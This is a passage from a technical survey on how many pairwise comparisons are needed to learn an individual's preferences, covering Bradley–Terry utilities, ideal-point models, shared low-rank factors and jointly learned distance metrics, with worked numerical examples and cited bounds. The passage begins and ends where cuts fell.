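The derivation also assumes that utility is linear in known features and that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and are independent given the weights. The prior must describe the actual population, since the error is an average over people drawn from the prior. A particular person may be easier to learn about than average. For example, a system that guesses zero without asking any questions describes someone well if their weights are all close to zero. Gassiat and Stoltz also require the prior's density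 to fall to zero at any finite boundary, which a normal prior satisfies but a uniform prior on an interval does not.

The bound of 1/(1 + m/(4d)) also applies to a system that chooses each question after hearing the previous answer, because no question can contribute more than 1/4. Choosing questions well can keep the two answers to each question about equally likely. On a fixed list with feature differences of length 1, some questions are easy and p(1 − p) averages 0.207 over the prior, so halving the variance with 50 features takes at least 242 answers. Adaptive questions could reduce this towards 200 but not below it, a much smaller saving than they offer with a perfectly consistent person.

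A system can predict some choices well even when the total error in its weights is large. Suppose all ten questions compare responses that differ only in length, by one unit. The variance of the weight on length could fall to 29 per cent of its original value, while the other 49 weights stay as uncertain as before. More than 98 per cent of the total variance remains, but the system has learned a good deal about choices between long and short responses.

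If the feature difference of a new pair points in a random direction, uncertainty about its utility gap falls on average by the same share as uncertainty about the weights. As a rough guide, assuming normal errors, a system that removes 5 per cent of the variance correctly predicts which response the person really prefers about 57 per cent of the time. Removing half of the variance raises this to 75 per cent.

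### Locating an ideal point

Missing directions cause the same problem in the ideal point model. Each answer shows which side of a flat boundary the person's ideal point is on, so moving the point parallel to that boundary doesn't change the answer. Suppose the ideal point is known to be within R of some centre. If m is smaller than d, some line through the centre is parallel to every boundary. Two people on that line, each R from the centre on opposite sides, give identical answers. Because they are 2R apart, no method can guarantee an error below R for both, and guessing the centre guarantees an error of at most R without asking any questions. The same limit applies to adaptive questions, since both people would be asked the same ones.

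Once m exceeds d, better guarantees become possible. For a fixed list of comparisons and perfectly consistent answers, Massimino and Davenport prove that if

m < (2/e) · (R/ε) · d,

then two possible ideal points at least ε apart give the same answers. Their proof starts from the number of regions into which m boundaries can divide d-dimensional space, which is at most (em/d)^d when m is at least d. Some region must therefore have at least the average volume. A region with a given volume cannot have a smaller diameter than a ball of that volume, so this region must contain two points that are far apart. To bring ε down to a tenth of R takes at least 15 fixed comparisons in two dimensions and 368 in fifty.

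Massimino and Davenport also show that randomly generated comparisons match this rate of growth to within a logarithmic factor. The constant in their proof is so loose that two dimensions and ε = R/10 would require over 200,000 comparisons, so the theorem is useful for estimating how the requirement grows but not how many questions to ask. The positions of the items also matter. If the items are bunched near the centre, nearly all the boundaries pass close to it and cannot show how far the person's ideal point is from it. Many boundaries miss the region where the ideal point could be if the items are spread too widely.

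Adaptive questions help a great deal when the person answers consistently. Since m answers can distinguish at most 2^m regions, the same volume argument shows that at least d·log₂(2R/ε) answers are needed. For fifty dimensions and ε = R/100, this minimum is 383, compared with 3,679 for a fixed list. Massimino and Davenport describe a procedure that comes within a logarithmic factor of the adaptive minimum. It asks a batch of questions, estimates the ideal point, and then draws new items from a distribution centred on that estimate and half as wide as the previous one. Each batch halves the error.

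Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, add logistic noise, which makes answers less reliable when the two items are nearly equally far from the ideal point. They assume that the ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere in a cube with sides of length 1. They prove that, for any way of choosing questions and any estimator, the average squared error is at least

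d · 2^(−2m/d) / (2πe).

The bound holds because one answer can supply at most one bit of information, so halving the typical error takes about d more answers in the best case. Since the squared error of guessing the cube's centre is d/12, the bound implies that at least 53 per cent of the prior variance remains after 10 answers in fifty dimensions. After 200 answers the figure is 0.3 per cent, far below the 50 per cent from the van Trees calculation. The models differ, but the gap arises mainly because this bound counts every answer as a full bit, however noisy it is.

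Canal and colleagues suspect that the missing penalty for noise is an artefact of their analysis, and the van Trees inequality supports this suspicion. If the distance between items is bounded and the noise level is fixed, the information grows at most in proportion to m, so the squared error cannot shrink faster than 1/m, even with the best possible questions. A designer could escape this limit in theory by using ever more extreme pairs, for which the model predicts ever more decisive answers. It is doubtful that people would answer that way, and in two of the three noise models that Canal and colleagues consider, the reliability constant falls as items get farther apart.

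The methods that Canal and colleagues prefer try to choose a question whose two answers are estimated to be about equally likely, and whose boundary cuts across the direction in which the user's ideal point is most uncertain. They tested these methods by simulating the answers of users placed at random on a map of 10,000 foods, which they had built from 958,479 public judgements of similarity. Over the course of 80 questions in four dimensions, the methods located the users more accurately than random questions did.

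Random questions did better than two older adaptive methods, one by Jamieson and Nowak and the other by Massimino and Davenport, neither of which models noise when selecting questions. The random questions were paired with an estimator that did model noise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how the questions were chosen. It does show that choosing questions adaptively does not by itself guarantee a better estimate. The methods ranked in the same order when the simulated noise differed from the noise the estimator assumed, but all the answers were simulated.

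### Predicting answers without recovering weights

A system can predict a person's answers accurately and still estimate their weights poorly, however much data it has. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies both prediction and weight estimation for a single linear utility, assuming that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. In its passive learning setting, the pairs come from a distribution that the system does not control. If the answers contain no noise, the number of comparisons needed for prediction again grows only in proportion to d.

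The weights may nevertheless be impossible to recover. Suppose the features are accuracy and brevity, and in every pair one response is both more accurate and briefer. Everyone prefers that response, whatever their weights. A system can predict every answer without having seen any, but it cannot distinguish a person who cares only about accuracy from one who cares only about brevity. Their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are √2 apart, so any single estimate is at least 0.7 away from one of them. More pairs of this kind would not help. Ge and colleagues proved that such distributions exist, not that every passive dataset has this defect. Pairs that trade accuracy against brevity in varying proportions would reveal the weights.

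Noise can make it possible to recover a person's preferences. Suppose one response is better by 0.5 on accuracy and by 0.1 on brevity. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who cares only about accuracy chooses it 62 per cent of the time, and a person who cares only about brevity chooses it 52 per cent of the time. As Ge and colleagues point out, the size of the gap can be inferred from how often people make mistakes. But telling these two people apart with 5 per cent error either way takes about 275 answers, and it depends entirely on mistakes having the assumed form. If both people are consistent, they always choose the same response, so their answers can't be used to tell them apart.

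For passive data under Bradley–Terry noise, Ge and colleagues cite a theorem by Zhu and colleagues which shows that the standard maximum likelihood estimate has an error of order √(d/m). This error weights each direction by how much the compared pairs vary in it. If the pairs don't vary in a direction, the estimate there can be arbitrarily wrong without affecting the measured error. The guarantee extends to the person's preference weights themselves only if the pairs vary by at least some minimum amount in every direction, which is impossible when m is smaller than d.

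Noise can also make prediction harder. Ge and colleagues show that if the pairs may come from any distribution, the number of answers needed to predict which response a person truly prefers can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The hard cases are pairs that she values almost equally, because her answers are then close to coin tosses. Wrong predictions about such pairs do her little harm. When the pairs are well spread out and the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model, the number of answers needed grows much more slowly.

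A system can close the gap between predicting a person's choices and recovering her weights by choosing which questions to ask. If the features are accuracy and brevity, it can begin with a pair in which A is better by 0.5 on accuracy and B is better by 0.5 on brevity. If the person chooses A, her weight on accuracy is above one half. The system can next offer an advantage of 0.25 on accuracy against 0.75 on brevity, which tests whether that weight is above three quarters. Each consistent answer halves the range of possible weights, and five answers narrow it to about 3 percentage points. For d features, Ge and colleagues prove that on the order of d·log(√d/ε) questions are enough to estimate the true weights to within a distance ε.

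Even when the gap is closed in this sense, the number of questions needed grows with d, and noise makes it much larger. Ge and colleagues handle noise by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. Their bound on the number of questions is of order 1/(p₀ − ½)², where p₀ is the chance of a correct answer at a utility gap of ε/√(d − 1). With standard Bradley–Terry noise and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1,600 for two features and 78,000 for fifty, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. The figures are this large because the search deliberately ends on near-ties and no utility gap on this scale can exceed 1. They are for one algorithm and are not a lower bound, but they are far more questions than any user would answer.

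The method also requires the system to create pairs with a specified feature difference. This is easy when the items are lists of numbers but hard when they are texts, because the system must write two responses that differ by a set amount in one chosen direction out of thousands.

### Using the estimate on new responses

An estimate that predicts a person's choices well may be enough if the system only has to rank responses like those the person has already compared. It becomes unreliable when the system searches for the response with the highest estimated utility, or when a developer trains a language model to produce such responses. Both processes move responses in any direction that raises estimated utility, including directions that the comparisons never tested.

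Suppose Ben, who cares only about examples, has answered many questions in which the longer response always had proportionally more examples. His answers show that adding one unit of both length and examples raises his utility by 1. A zero-mean prior that treats the two features alike gives each a weight of 0.5. This estimate predicts all his logged choices as well as the true weights would. But length is easier to add than good examples. If the system makes a response 4 units longer without adding an example, the response's estimated utility rises by 2, and the system predicts that Ben will prefer the new version 88 per cent of the time, when he is actually indifferent. Testing the estimate on held-out logged comparisons would not reveal the error, because length and examples move together in those too.

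With only a few answers, even a system that handles its uncertainty correctly misses most of the possible benefit. Suppose a person has the 50 standard normal weights described earlier, and the system can move a response one unit in any direction from a baseline. Moving in the direction of the true weights would raise the person's utility by about 7 on average. After ten questions from a fixed list, the best choice is to move in the direction of the average of the weights that are still plausible. At least 48 of the 50 units of prior variance remain, so the squared length of that average vector is at most 2 on average. The expected gain is then at most √2, or about a fifth of the gain with full knowledge. With 200 answers, the limit rises to about 71 per cent of that gain.

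A developer who knows which way the search is moving can ask the person to compare responses that differ in that direction. In Ben's case, comparing the padded response with the original would separate his preference for length from his preference for examples, which none of his earlier answers could do.

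## How data from other people lowers the number of answers needed

One more question could fill the gap in Ben's answers. Correlations learned from other people's answers can sometimes fill it without asking him, and using them saves the most questions when people's preferences differ in only a few ways.

### Tastes built from a few shared factors

The utilities of K people for N items form a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. If different people's utilities are unrelated, one person's answers carry no information about anyone else. The low-rank assumption relates them through r shared factors. Each item has a score on each factor, written as a vector v, and each person has a weight for each factor, written as a vector a. The person's utility for the item is a·v.

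Suppose three items score 2, 1 and −1 on a single factor, and a person's utility for an item is its score multiplied by her weight on that factor. A person with a weight of 1 has utilities of 2, 1 and −1, and a person with a weight of −0.5 has utilities of −1, −0.5 and 0.5. If the three scores are already known from other people's answers, a new person who prefers the third item to the first must have a negative weight, provided her answers always match her utilities. She therefore also prefers the third to the second and the second to the first, so one answer determines her preferences in all three pairs.

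One factor can represent quality that everyone values, and the others can account for disagreement. If there is only one factor and everyone has the same weight on it, everyone has the same ranking.

With 100,000 people, 10,000 items and five factors, the table has a billion cells, but r(K + N) = 550,000 numbers generate all of them. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a shop that cannot sensibly ask a customer to compare a car with a watch. Her choices among cars can help predict her choices among watches if some of the same factors influence both.

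### From pooled answers to one person's weights

The system starts out knowing neither the items' scores nor the people's weights. Park, Neeman and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, estimate them by alternating between the two:

1. Record each answer together with the two items and the person who gave it.
2. Give every person a provisional set of r weights.
3. Hold the weights fixed and fit the items' scores to everyone's answers. The predicted utility gap between items A and B is a·(v_A − v_B), so each answer provides evidence about the scores of two items.
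4. Hold the scores fixed and fit each person's weights to that person's answers alone. The items now have r known features, so this step is the single-person problem with r in place of d.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle, penalising large values throughout.

The resulting factors need not match recognisable qualities such as humour or length. If the system replaces the factors with mixtures of them and adjusts everyone's weights to compensate, every utility stays the same, so the answers cannot be used to choose between the original factors and the mixtures.

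Alternating can also stop at a solution that is not the best one. Park and colleagues prove their guarantee for a different procedure, which fits the whole table at once while limiting its nuclear norm, a measure that tends to be small when a few factors explain most of the variation. That procedure would have a billion variables in the example above. *Sample Efficient Linear Meta-Learning by Alternating Minimization* (2021) proves a guarantee for an alternating method, but the guarantee is for numerical responses instead of choices, and it requires the number of responses per person to grow with the logarithm of the number of people.

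### How many answers each person must give

Park and colleagues assume that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the compared pairs are random and reasonably balanced across people and items. They measure the average loss over all people and pairs, beyond the loss of someone who knew the true table. No method can guarantee an excess loss smaller than a constant times

√(r(1 + N/K)/m),

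and their procedure achieves this rate up to a further constant and a factor of log(K + N). They conclude that about r(1 + N/K) comparisons per person are necessary, and that this number is sufficient up to logarithmic factors. The expression is simply the number of unknowns, r(K + N), divided by the number of people.

For five factors, 10,000 items and 100,000 people, it equals 5 × 1.1 = 5.5. Without other people's data, ranking 10,000 items that could come in any order would take at least 118,000 answers from one person. But 5.5 is a scale, not a sufficient number of questions. The sufficient condition multiplies it by a squared logarithm, about 135 here, which gives roughly 740 before any constants. Halving the excess loss takes four times as many answers.

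When the items are new each time, as a chatbot's responses are, the system has to learn how d known features combine into r factors. Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023), in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, study this problem for yes-or-no labels without assuming how the features are distributed. They find that each of the K people must supply on the order of (r + dr/K)/ε² labels for the average error rate to come within ε of the best achievable. The numerator is r(1 + d/K), the same expression with features in place of items. In their setting, sharing data does not reduce the total number of labels needed if K is no larger than r.

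| People (K) | r(1 + N/K) for r = 5, N = 10,000 items | r(1 + d/K) for r = 5, d = 3,072 features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 505 | 159 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.05 | 5.02 |

Adding people greatly reduces the number of answers needed at first, but neither column can fall below r because an individual's five weights can be learned only from that individual's answers.

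Park and colleagues also tested their alternating method on film ratings. They gave it n ratings per person, which it converted into as many as n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. In a harder test, they gave it only n comparisons per person, choosing those with the largest difference in ratings. They scored the predicted top ten films from 0 to 1, with higher scores when a person's favourites came near the top.

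| Dataset | n | One ranking for everyone | Personalised, n ratings | Personalised, n comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 20 | 0.750 | 0.731 | 0.700 |
| MovieLens 1M | 50 | 0.750 | 0.771 | 0.739 |
| MovieLens 1M | 100 | 0.748 | 0.790 | 0.751 |
| Netflix | 20 | 0.761 | 0.713 | 0.682 |
| Netflix | 50 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.711 |
| Netflix | 100 | 0.766 | 0.801 | 0.739 |

With 20 ratings per person, ignoring individual differences worked better than modelling them. With 100 comparisons per person, personalisation barely helped on one dataset and still made results worse on the other, even though Netflix had 480,000 users. The last column is not entirely fair, since the single ranking appears to have had all the comparisons implied by the ratings. Even so, 20 comparisons are more than most chatbot users provide.

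### Types of people

A simpler assumption is that each person belongs to one of r types and that everyone of the same type has the same utilities. Negahban and colleagues point out that this is a special case of r factors, in which each person has a weight of 1 on one factor and 0 on the rest.

*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) gives an algorithm that sorts people into types before estimating any utilities. For each person, it subtracts each item's losses from its wins. The resulting list of N numbers, one per item, is much shorter and less noisy than a list of every possible pair. The algorithm compresses these lists to r dimensions and groups people whose compressed lists are similar. It then fits one Bradley–Terry model to each group, using a second sample of the answers so that errors in the grouping do not bias the fit.

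Wu and colleagues prove that the estimated utilities stay close to the truth even though a few people will be put in the wrong group, because most of the answers in each group come from people who belong there. When the numbers of people and items are similar, each person must provide on the order of r² comparisons, times powers of logarithms. The proof assumes types of equal size whose utilities are random and independent, so that any two types differ on many items, but real groups may differ on only a few.

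The theorem is of no use for planning a survey. If the 100,000 people in the earlier example fall into five types and there are 10,000 items, its stated condition requires about 7.8 million comparisons per person. It then guarantees only that at most 9 per cent of each group is misplaced. Most of the 7.8 million comes from the constant 256 and three logarithmic factors, which multiply r², or 25 for five types.

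Negahban and colleagues prove that if each person ranks k items instead of making a single choice, the required sample size falls by a factor of k. Ranking eight items instead of four therefore roughly halves the number of rankings needed, although it raises the number of pairs in each ranking from 6 to 28. They also show that no method can improve on their estimate of the table by more than logarithmic factors.

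### What a new person must still answer

Even if millions of earlier answers have determined the factors exactly, a newcomer still has r unknown weights, and the van Trees bound from the previous section applies with r in place of d. With five factors and the same assumptions about scale, at least 67 per cent of the variance in her weights remains after ten answers, compared with 95 per cent for 50 separate features. By the rough guide given earlier, a system could correctly predict which of two responses she really prefers up to about 70 per cent of the time with five factors, compared with 57 per cent with 50 features. Reducing the variance to a fifth of its initial value takes at least 80 answers with five factors.

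Fewer comparisons are needed if a person answers consistently. When the factors are known, correctly predicting 90 per cent of that person's answers takes on the order of r/0.1, or 50, comparisons. The same calculation with 3,072 unshared features gave tens of thousands.

A few answers can be enough if the system only has to decide which of several known types a newcomer belongs to. Suppose there are two equally common types, and on each of five questions one type favours A by a utility gap of 1 while the other favours B by the same amount. The majority of the newcomer's answers then identifies her type 88 per cent of the time. The types have to disagree on the questions asked, and a system can choose such questions only after it has learned the types.

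Other people's answers also show which weights are common, which gives the system a better starting guess. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tests this with students simulated by language models. Each student asks a chatbot tutor 24 questions and chooses between two answers to each. The system learns the distribution of preferences from earlier students and uses it as the starting guess for each new student. It removed 44 to 48 per cent of the avoidable loss from choosing teaching styles at random, though that figure also includes what the system learned from each student's own choices.

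### Learning the shared factors from very short records

A system may be able to learn the factors even when it has too few answers to learn any one person's weights. Aliakbarpour and colleagues study the minimum number of labels per person this requires. In their setting, everyone's yes-or-no labels depend on the same r combinations of features, and each person has their own boundary between yes and no. If the labels contain no errors, r + 2 labels per person are enough to learn the combinations, but r + 1 are not, no matter how many people take part.

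Some boundary almost always fits r + 1 labels, whichever combinations the system assumes, so those labels cannot be used to rule out a wrong assumption. With one more label, some records become contradictory. The algorithm tries different combinations and keeps the ones that leave the fewest such records.

Pairwise comparisons require slightly fewer answers, because swapping A and B must reverse the answer. The boundary must therefore pass through zero, and the same reasoning lowers the minimum to r + 1. With one shared factor, such as length, two answers can be informative. A consistent person who chooses the longer response once and the shorter response once cannot be judging by length alone. A single answer would fit either a preference for longer responses or a preference for shorter ones.

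When each person supplies only a few labels, the worst-case formula requires an enormous number of people. For yes-or-no labels with r = 5, d = 50 and an error of 10 per cent, it gives about four trillion, even without its constants. Aliakbarpour and colleagues do not prove that so many are necessary, and their requirement is far lower when each person supplies more labels.

With stronger assumptions about the questions, two answers per person are enough for any r, but one can be too few. Suppose half of a population likes long responses and half dislikes them equally strongly, while nobody cares about formality. If each person answers one question, every response wins half the time on average, whatever its length. The data would look the same if people were divided over formality instead, so we could not tell which feature matters even with one answer each from a billion people.

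Suppose each person answers two questions about length, and on both questions some people prefer the longer response by a utility gap of 1 while others prefer the shorter one by the same gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 61 per cent of people choose the longer response both times or the shorter response both times. On two questions about formality, only 50 per cent choose the same way both times. A few hundred people are enough to show this difference clearly, although the system still has only weak evidence about any one person's taste.

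Duchi, Feldman and colleagues (2022), in *Subspace Recovery from Heterogeneous Data with Non-isotropic Noise*, turn this idea into a general method. For pairwise comparisons it works as follows:

1. For each answer, subtract the features of the rejected response from those of the chosen one. If the questions vary equally in all directions, this difference points on average in the direction of the person's weights.
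2. Take two such differences from the same person and form their outer product, which is a d × d matrix.
3. Average these matrices over all the people. The noise in the two answers is independent, so it cancels out, leaving only what the answers have in common, which is the person's taste.
4. Find the r directions in which the average matrix is largest. These estimate the shared factors.

Multiplying a difference by itself would not work because its noise would not cancel. Duchi and colleagues describe noise that exactly hides the shared direction when each person contributes one data point. They prove their results for noisy vectors and numerical responses. The version for A-or-B answers relies on the questions being evenly spread.

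*Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2020) shows that the shared directions can be recovered even when each person gives too few numerical responses for any method to recover that person's weights. With a fixed number of responses per person, its estimator needs about d × r people, ignoring logarithmic terms, which would be 250 people for 50 features and five factors. However, the estimator weights each question by the square of the response, so it cannot learn the directions from A-or-B answers coded as 1 or −1, whose square is always 1. It also needs the features to be evenly spread in all directions. *Trace norm regularization for multi-task learning with scarce data* (2022) reports that the estimator can fail when they are not, and that it does much worse in practice than alternatives without such strong guarantees.

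The total number of answers must still be large compared with d, the number of features. *Few-shot Multi-Task Learning of Linear Invariant Features with Meta Subspace Pursuit* (2024) gives a minimum error in the estimated directions on the order of √(dr/(Km)) for r factors and m numerical answers from each of K people. An error of 1 means that at least one direction is completely wrong. With 3,072 features, five factors and five answers from each of 100,000 people, the formula gives about 0.18. For the 131 users who remained after Ryan and colleagues filtered their Arena data, with a median of 7 comparisons each, it gives 2.6 even with only two factors. A dataset of that size is too small to learn the factors from scratch, unless the responses being compared vary in far fewer than 3,072 directions.

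### Why the other people must differ

A system can learn a factor only from people whose choices depend on it. If everyone it observes likes humour and brevity equally, it can learn the combined value of the two but cannot separate them. Data from a million more people with the same taste would not help it learn the preferences of a newcomer who likes humour and dislikes brevity.

The bound that Duchi and colleagues prove for numerical responses requires more of them when a taste is rare. If only one person in a hundred cares about a factor, and the others give it no weight, the average squared weight on it is a hundredth of what it would be if everyone cared that much. The bound then requires 10,000 times as many responses in total.

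*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) presents a theory of personalised language models in which diversity is the central condition. The theory covers a fixed set of users who keep returning. Each user's reward for a response is a·v, and the system learns the weights a and the scores v while it is in use. The system's regret in one round is the reward the user loses when its top-ranked response is not the best one for that user.

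Kang's definition of diversity concerns alternative models that have almost the right weights for every user but wrong factor scores that lead them to recommend worse responses. Let g be the difference between an alternative's scores for a response and the true scores. For a user with weights a, the alternative's reward estimate is off by about a·g. Diversity holds if the average of (a·g)² over users and responses stays above some positive level for all such alternatives, however close their weights are to the true ones. Every harmful mistake about the factors must therefore noticeably change the predicted choices of at least some users. This condition is met if the users' weights span all r dimensions.

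Under this condition, Kang proves that a greedy learner has bounded total regret. The learner repeatedly fits the model to all past choices and favours the responses that look best. Any wrong model that would lead to worse responses also predicts the choices less well than the true model does. The probability that the learner still uses such a model therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the expected losses have a finite sum. When the data come from a fixed log instead, the number of comparisons needed to bring expected regret below ε grows only as log(1/ε).

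The other half of the theorem uses the two-worlds argument. If diversity fails, two models exist that predict almost the same choices but recommend different responses. Any learner that keeps sampling broadly from the original language model must then have total regret of at least a constant times log T after T rounds in one of the two worlds. Kang concludes that diversity is necessary and sufficient for bounded regret.

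The claim of necessity is doubtful, because the theorem's other assumptions seem to guarantee diversity already. They require the set of possible models to be compact (roughly, bounded and including its limits) and every user's best response to beat the next best by a fixed margin. If harmful alternatives came ever closer to predicting the true choices, their rewards would approach the true rewards. Once the difference was smaller than the margin, they would recommend the same responses and cause no regret. Kang's result for fixed logs assumes only compactness and the margin.

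The regret bound also allows very slow learning. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the closest harmful alternative predicts choices worse by 0.01 in average log-likelihood, the bound is more than 15 million times the largest possible loss in a single round. In Kang's simulation, 10 users with 10 latent factors answered 400,000 questions in total, about 40,000 each. Total regret flattened early, but in one of the three runs the system still made a mistake after round 379,000. The theorem concerns what a varied group of users makes possible in the long run and does not cover users who answer only five questions.

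### People outside the shared factors

Pooling data from other people reduces the number of answers needed from each person because it lets the system rule out most conceivable tastes. If a person has one of the tastes the system ruled out, the system will model her preferences incorrectly, however many other people it observes.

Suppose the shared factors are length and formality, and a new user cares only about whether a reply draws on her faith. In the comparisons she sees, the replies that draw on it happen to be longer. The system has no factor for faith, so it estimates that she prefers long replies and starts giving her long secular ones. Data from other users cannot correct this unless enough of them share her preference for the system to learn a new factor.

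The error grows with the share of her taste that lies outside the factors. Let w be her true weights on all d features, and split it into a part that the shared factors can express and a part at right angles to them. A system restricted to the factors can learn only the first part, however many questions she answers. If new questions vary equally in all directions, the system predicts her preferences correctly about 90 per cent of the time when the second part accounts for 10 per cent of the squared length of w, and about 80 per cent of the time when it accounts for 36 per cent. If the second part accounts for all of it, the predictions are no better than guessing.

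A few answers are not enough to tell whether someone is in this position. Suppose the system predicts 73 per cent of a typical person's answers correctly and 50 per cent of an outsider's. In a test on five answers, it would get at least three right for half of outsiders and fewer than three right for 12 per cent of typical people. Average accuracy is also a poor way to detect the problem. If 1 per cent of users are complete outsiders and the system is 80 per cent accurate for everyone else, its overall accuracy is 79.7 per cent. The guarantees of Park and colleagues are averages of this kind, so they can hold even if the system serves a small group badly.

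Adding factors lets the model fit more people, but it also raises the number of answers everyone must give. In the example with 100,000 people, going from 5 factors to 20 increases the scale from 5.5 to 22 answers per person. A system can instead let each person's preferences depart from the shared factors and penalise large departures. This can correct a bad fit for someone who answers many questions, but a few answers are not enough to estimate a departure's d separate weights.

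## When data from other people does not help

Pooling works well when each person has only r unknown weights. But if each person has d unknown numbers and answers d questions or fewer, other people's answers can be no help, even for learning something that everyone shares. The theorem by Wang and colleagues in the first section shows this for the ideal point model, where the shared unknown is the distance measure.

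### An unknown distance measure

The ideal point model's predictions depend on how distance is measured. Most work on the model uses straight-line distance between feature vectors, as Xu and Davenport (2020) point out in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, and recent work such as *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) still does. Straight-line distance treats all features as equally important and does not let them interact. Xu and Davenport give the example of a shopper who wants one material in a $50 shoe and a different one in a $200 shoe. In *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) consider it a strong assumption that straight-line distance between a language model's representations matches human judgements of similarity.

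A more flexible choice describes distance with a d × d matrix M. The squared distance between an item x and a person's ideal point z is then

(x − z)ᵀM(x − z).

The diagonal entries of M weight the features, and the other entries let pairs of features interact. If M is the identity matrix, the result is ordinary squared distance. If M is the diagonal matrix diag(4, 1), a difference of one unit in the first feature counts as much as a difference of two units in the second. The work described here assumes that everyone shares M but has their own ideal point, since people often agree on which items are similar even when they want different things.

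Suppose that a person comparing A with B reports exactly how strongly they prefer A. This strength s is the squared distance to B minus the squared distance to A, so it is positive when A is nearer. The term zᵀMz appears in both squared distances and cancels, which leaves

s = x_BᵀMx_B − x_AᵀMx_A + v·(x_B − x_A), where v = −2Mz.

The first two terms depend only on the items and the shared M, while the last term depends on the person through v, which has d coordinates. If M is known and invertible, v and the ideal point z determine each other, so we can treat v as the unknown for each person. Each reported strength then gives a linear equation in M and v.

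M is symmetric, so it has d(d+1)/2 separate entries, and K people have dK unknown coordinates between them. Finding all of these numbers takes at least as many equations, which means an average of at least

d + d(d+1)/(2K)

answers per person. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, prove that this minimum is correct and that well-chosen questions achieve it. The questions must also cover at least d(d+1)/2 + d + 1 different items, which is 1,326 for 50 features.

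| People (K) | 10 features | 50 features | 3,072 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 1,325 | 4,723,200 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 62.8 | 50,273 |
| 10,000 | just over 10 | 50.1 | 3,544 |
| 1,000,000 | just over 10 | just over 50 | 3,077 |

Adding people spreads the comparisons needed to learn M across more of them, but the average number per person always stays above d. Even enough comparisons can fail if the items are badly chosen. Canal and colleagues describe a set of d items, each with a 1 on its own feature and zeros elsewhere. Under ordinary distance, a person whose ideal point has equal coordinates is equally far from all of these items. Every preference strength is then zero, so no number of comparisons between these items can show where the ideal point is.

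Canal and colleagues prove that when people answer random A-or-B questions, the average prediction loss exceeds the best achievable by at most an amount of order √((d + d²/K)/m), ignoring logarithmic factors. To keep this bound fixed, the number of answers per person, m, has to grow in proportion to d + d²/K. The first term comes from learning the person's own ideal point, and the second from learning M, which is shared across all K people. With 50 features, d + d²/K is 2,550 for one person, 75 for each of 100 people, and close to 50 for each of 10,000.

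Joint learning has also been tested on real preferences. In an existing dataset, 48 people had each made 1,332 comparisons, covering all pairs of 37 colours in both orders. Three numbers described each colour, on a scale designed so that equal distances look like equal differences. Learning M together with the ideal points predicted held-out choices markedly better than using ordinary distance. The learned M gave most of its weight to lightness, so the distances that matter for preference differ from perceived distances.

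With fewer than about 20 answers per person, one M for everyone predicted slightly better than a separate M for each person. With many more answers, a separate M for each person appeared to do better, which suggests that people's distance measures differ somewhat. The experiment had only three features, so even 20 answers are nearly seven times d, and the results don't show what happens when a person answers fewer questions than there are features.

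### Why every distance measure can fit the data

The theorem of Wang and colleagues covers that case. It assumes that the compared items are in general position, meaning that the feature differences of any set of at most d pairs are linearly independent if the pairs form no closed loop (such as A with B, B with C and C with A). Items drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy this condition with probability 1. The points (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1) do not satisfy it, because the second minus the first equals the fourth minus the third.

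Suppose each person reports exact strengths for at most d pairs of such items. By the theorem, for every alternative matrix M′, some set of ideal points reproduces everyone's reports, even if there are infinitely many people. M′ can be any matrix that gives a positive distance between different points.

The proof works on one person at a time:

1. Replace the true M with any M′. For each pair that the person compared, this changes the part of the strength that depends only on the items.
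2. Look for a new vector v′ whose contribution v′·(x_B − x_A) cancels the change for every pair. This gives at most d linear equations in the d coordinates of v′.
3. If the pairs form no loop, their feature differences are independent, so the equations have a solution. If they do form a loop, the last strength in the loop follows from the others and adds no new condition.
4. Convert v′ into an ideal point, z′ = −½M′⁻¹v′.
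5. Do the same for every other person. Each has their own v′, so one person's equations place no restriction on anyone else's.

Exact strengths give more information than any choices between A and B. A consistent person's choice gives only the sign of s, and under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of choosing A depends only on s. The theorem therefore also applies to ordinary comparisons, however often each question is repeated.

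Here is an example with two features. A person compares an item at (0, 0) with one at (2, 0), and then with one at (0, 2). She reports a strength of 2 in favour of (0, 0) both times. Two explanations fit:

| | M is the identity matrix | M is diag(4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal point | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.875, 0.5) |
| Squared distance to (0, 0) | 0.5 | 3.3125 |
| Squared distance to (2, 0) | 2.5 | 5.3125 |
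| Squared distance to (0, 2) | 2.5 | 5.3125 |
| Squared distance to (1.2, 0) | 0.74 | 0.6725 |

Both explanations fit her two answers, but she prefers (0, 0) to (1.2, 0) under the identity matrix and (1.2, 0) to (0, 0) under diag(4, 1). Her answers also do not show whether the features interact, because a matrix with ones on the diagonal and 0.5 off the diagonal fits them too, with an ideal point at (1/3, 1/3).

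If a million other people answer the same two questions, we can still keep diag(4, 1) and choose an ideal point for each person that fits their answers, whatever strengths they report. The same is true if they compare different pairs, as long as each person compares at most two pairs and the items are in general position.

### Only surplus answers inform what is shared

A third answer from the same person can help. Suppose she also compares (0, 0) with (1, 1). Adding half of each of her first two strengths and subtracting the third cancels both coordinates of v and leaves

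M₁₁ + M₂₂ − 2M₁₂,

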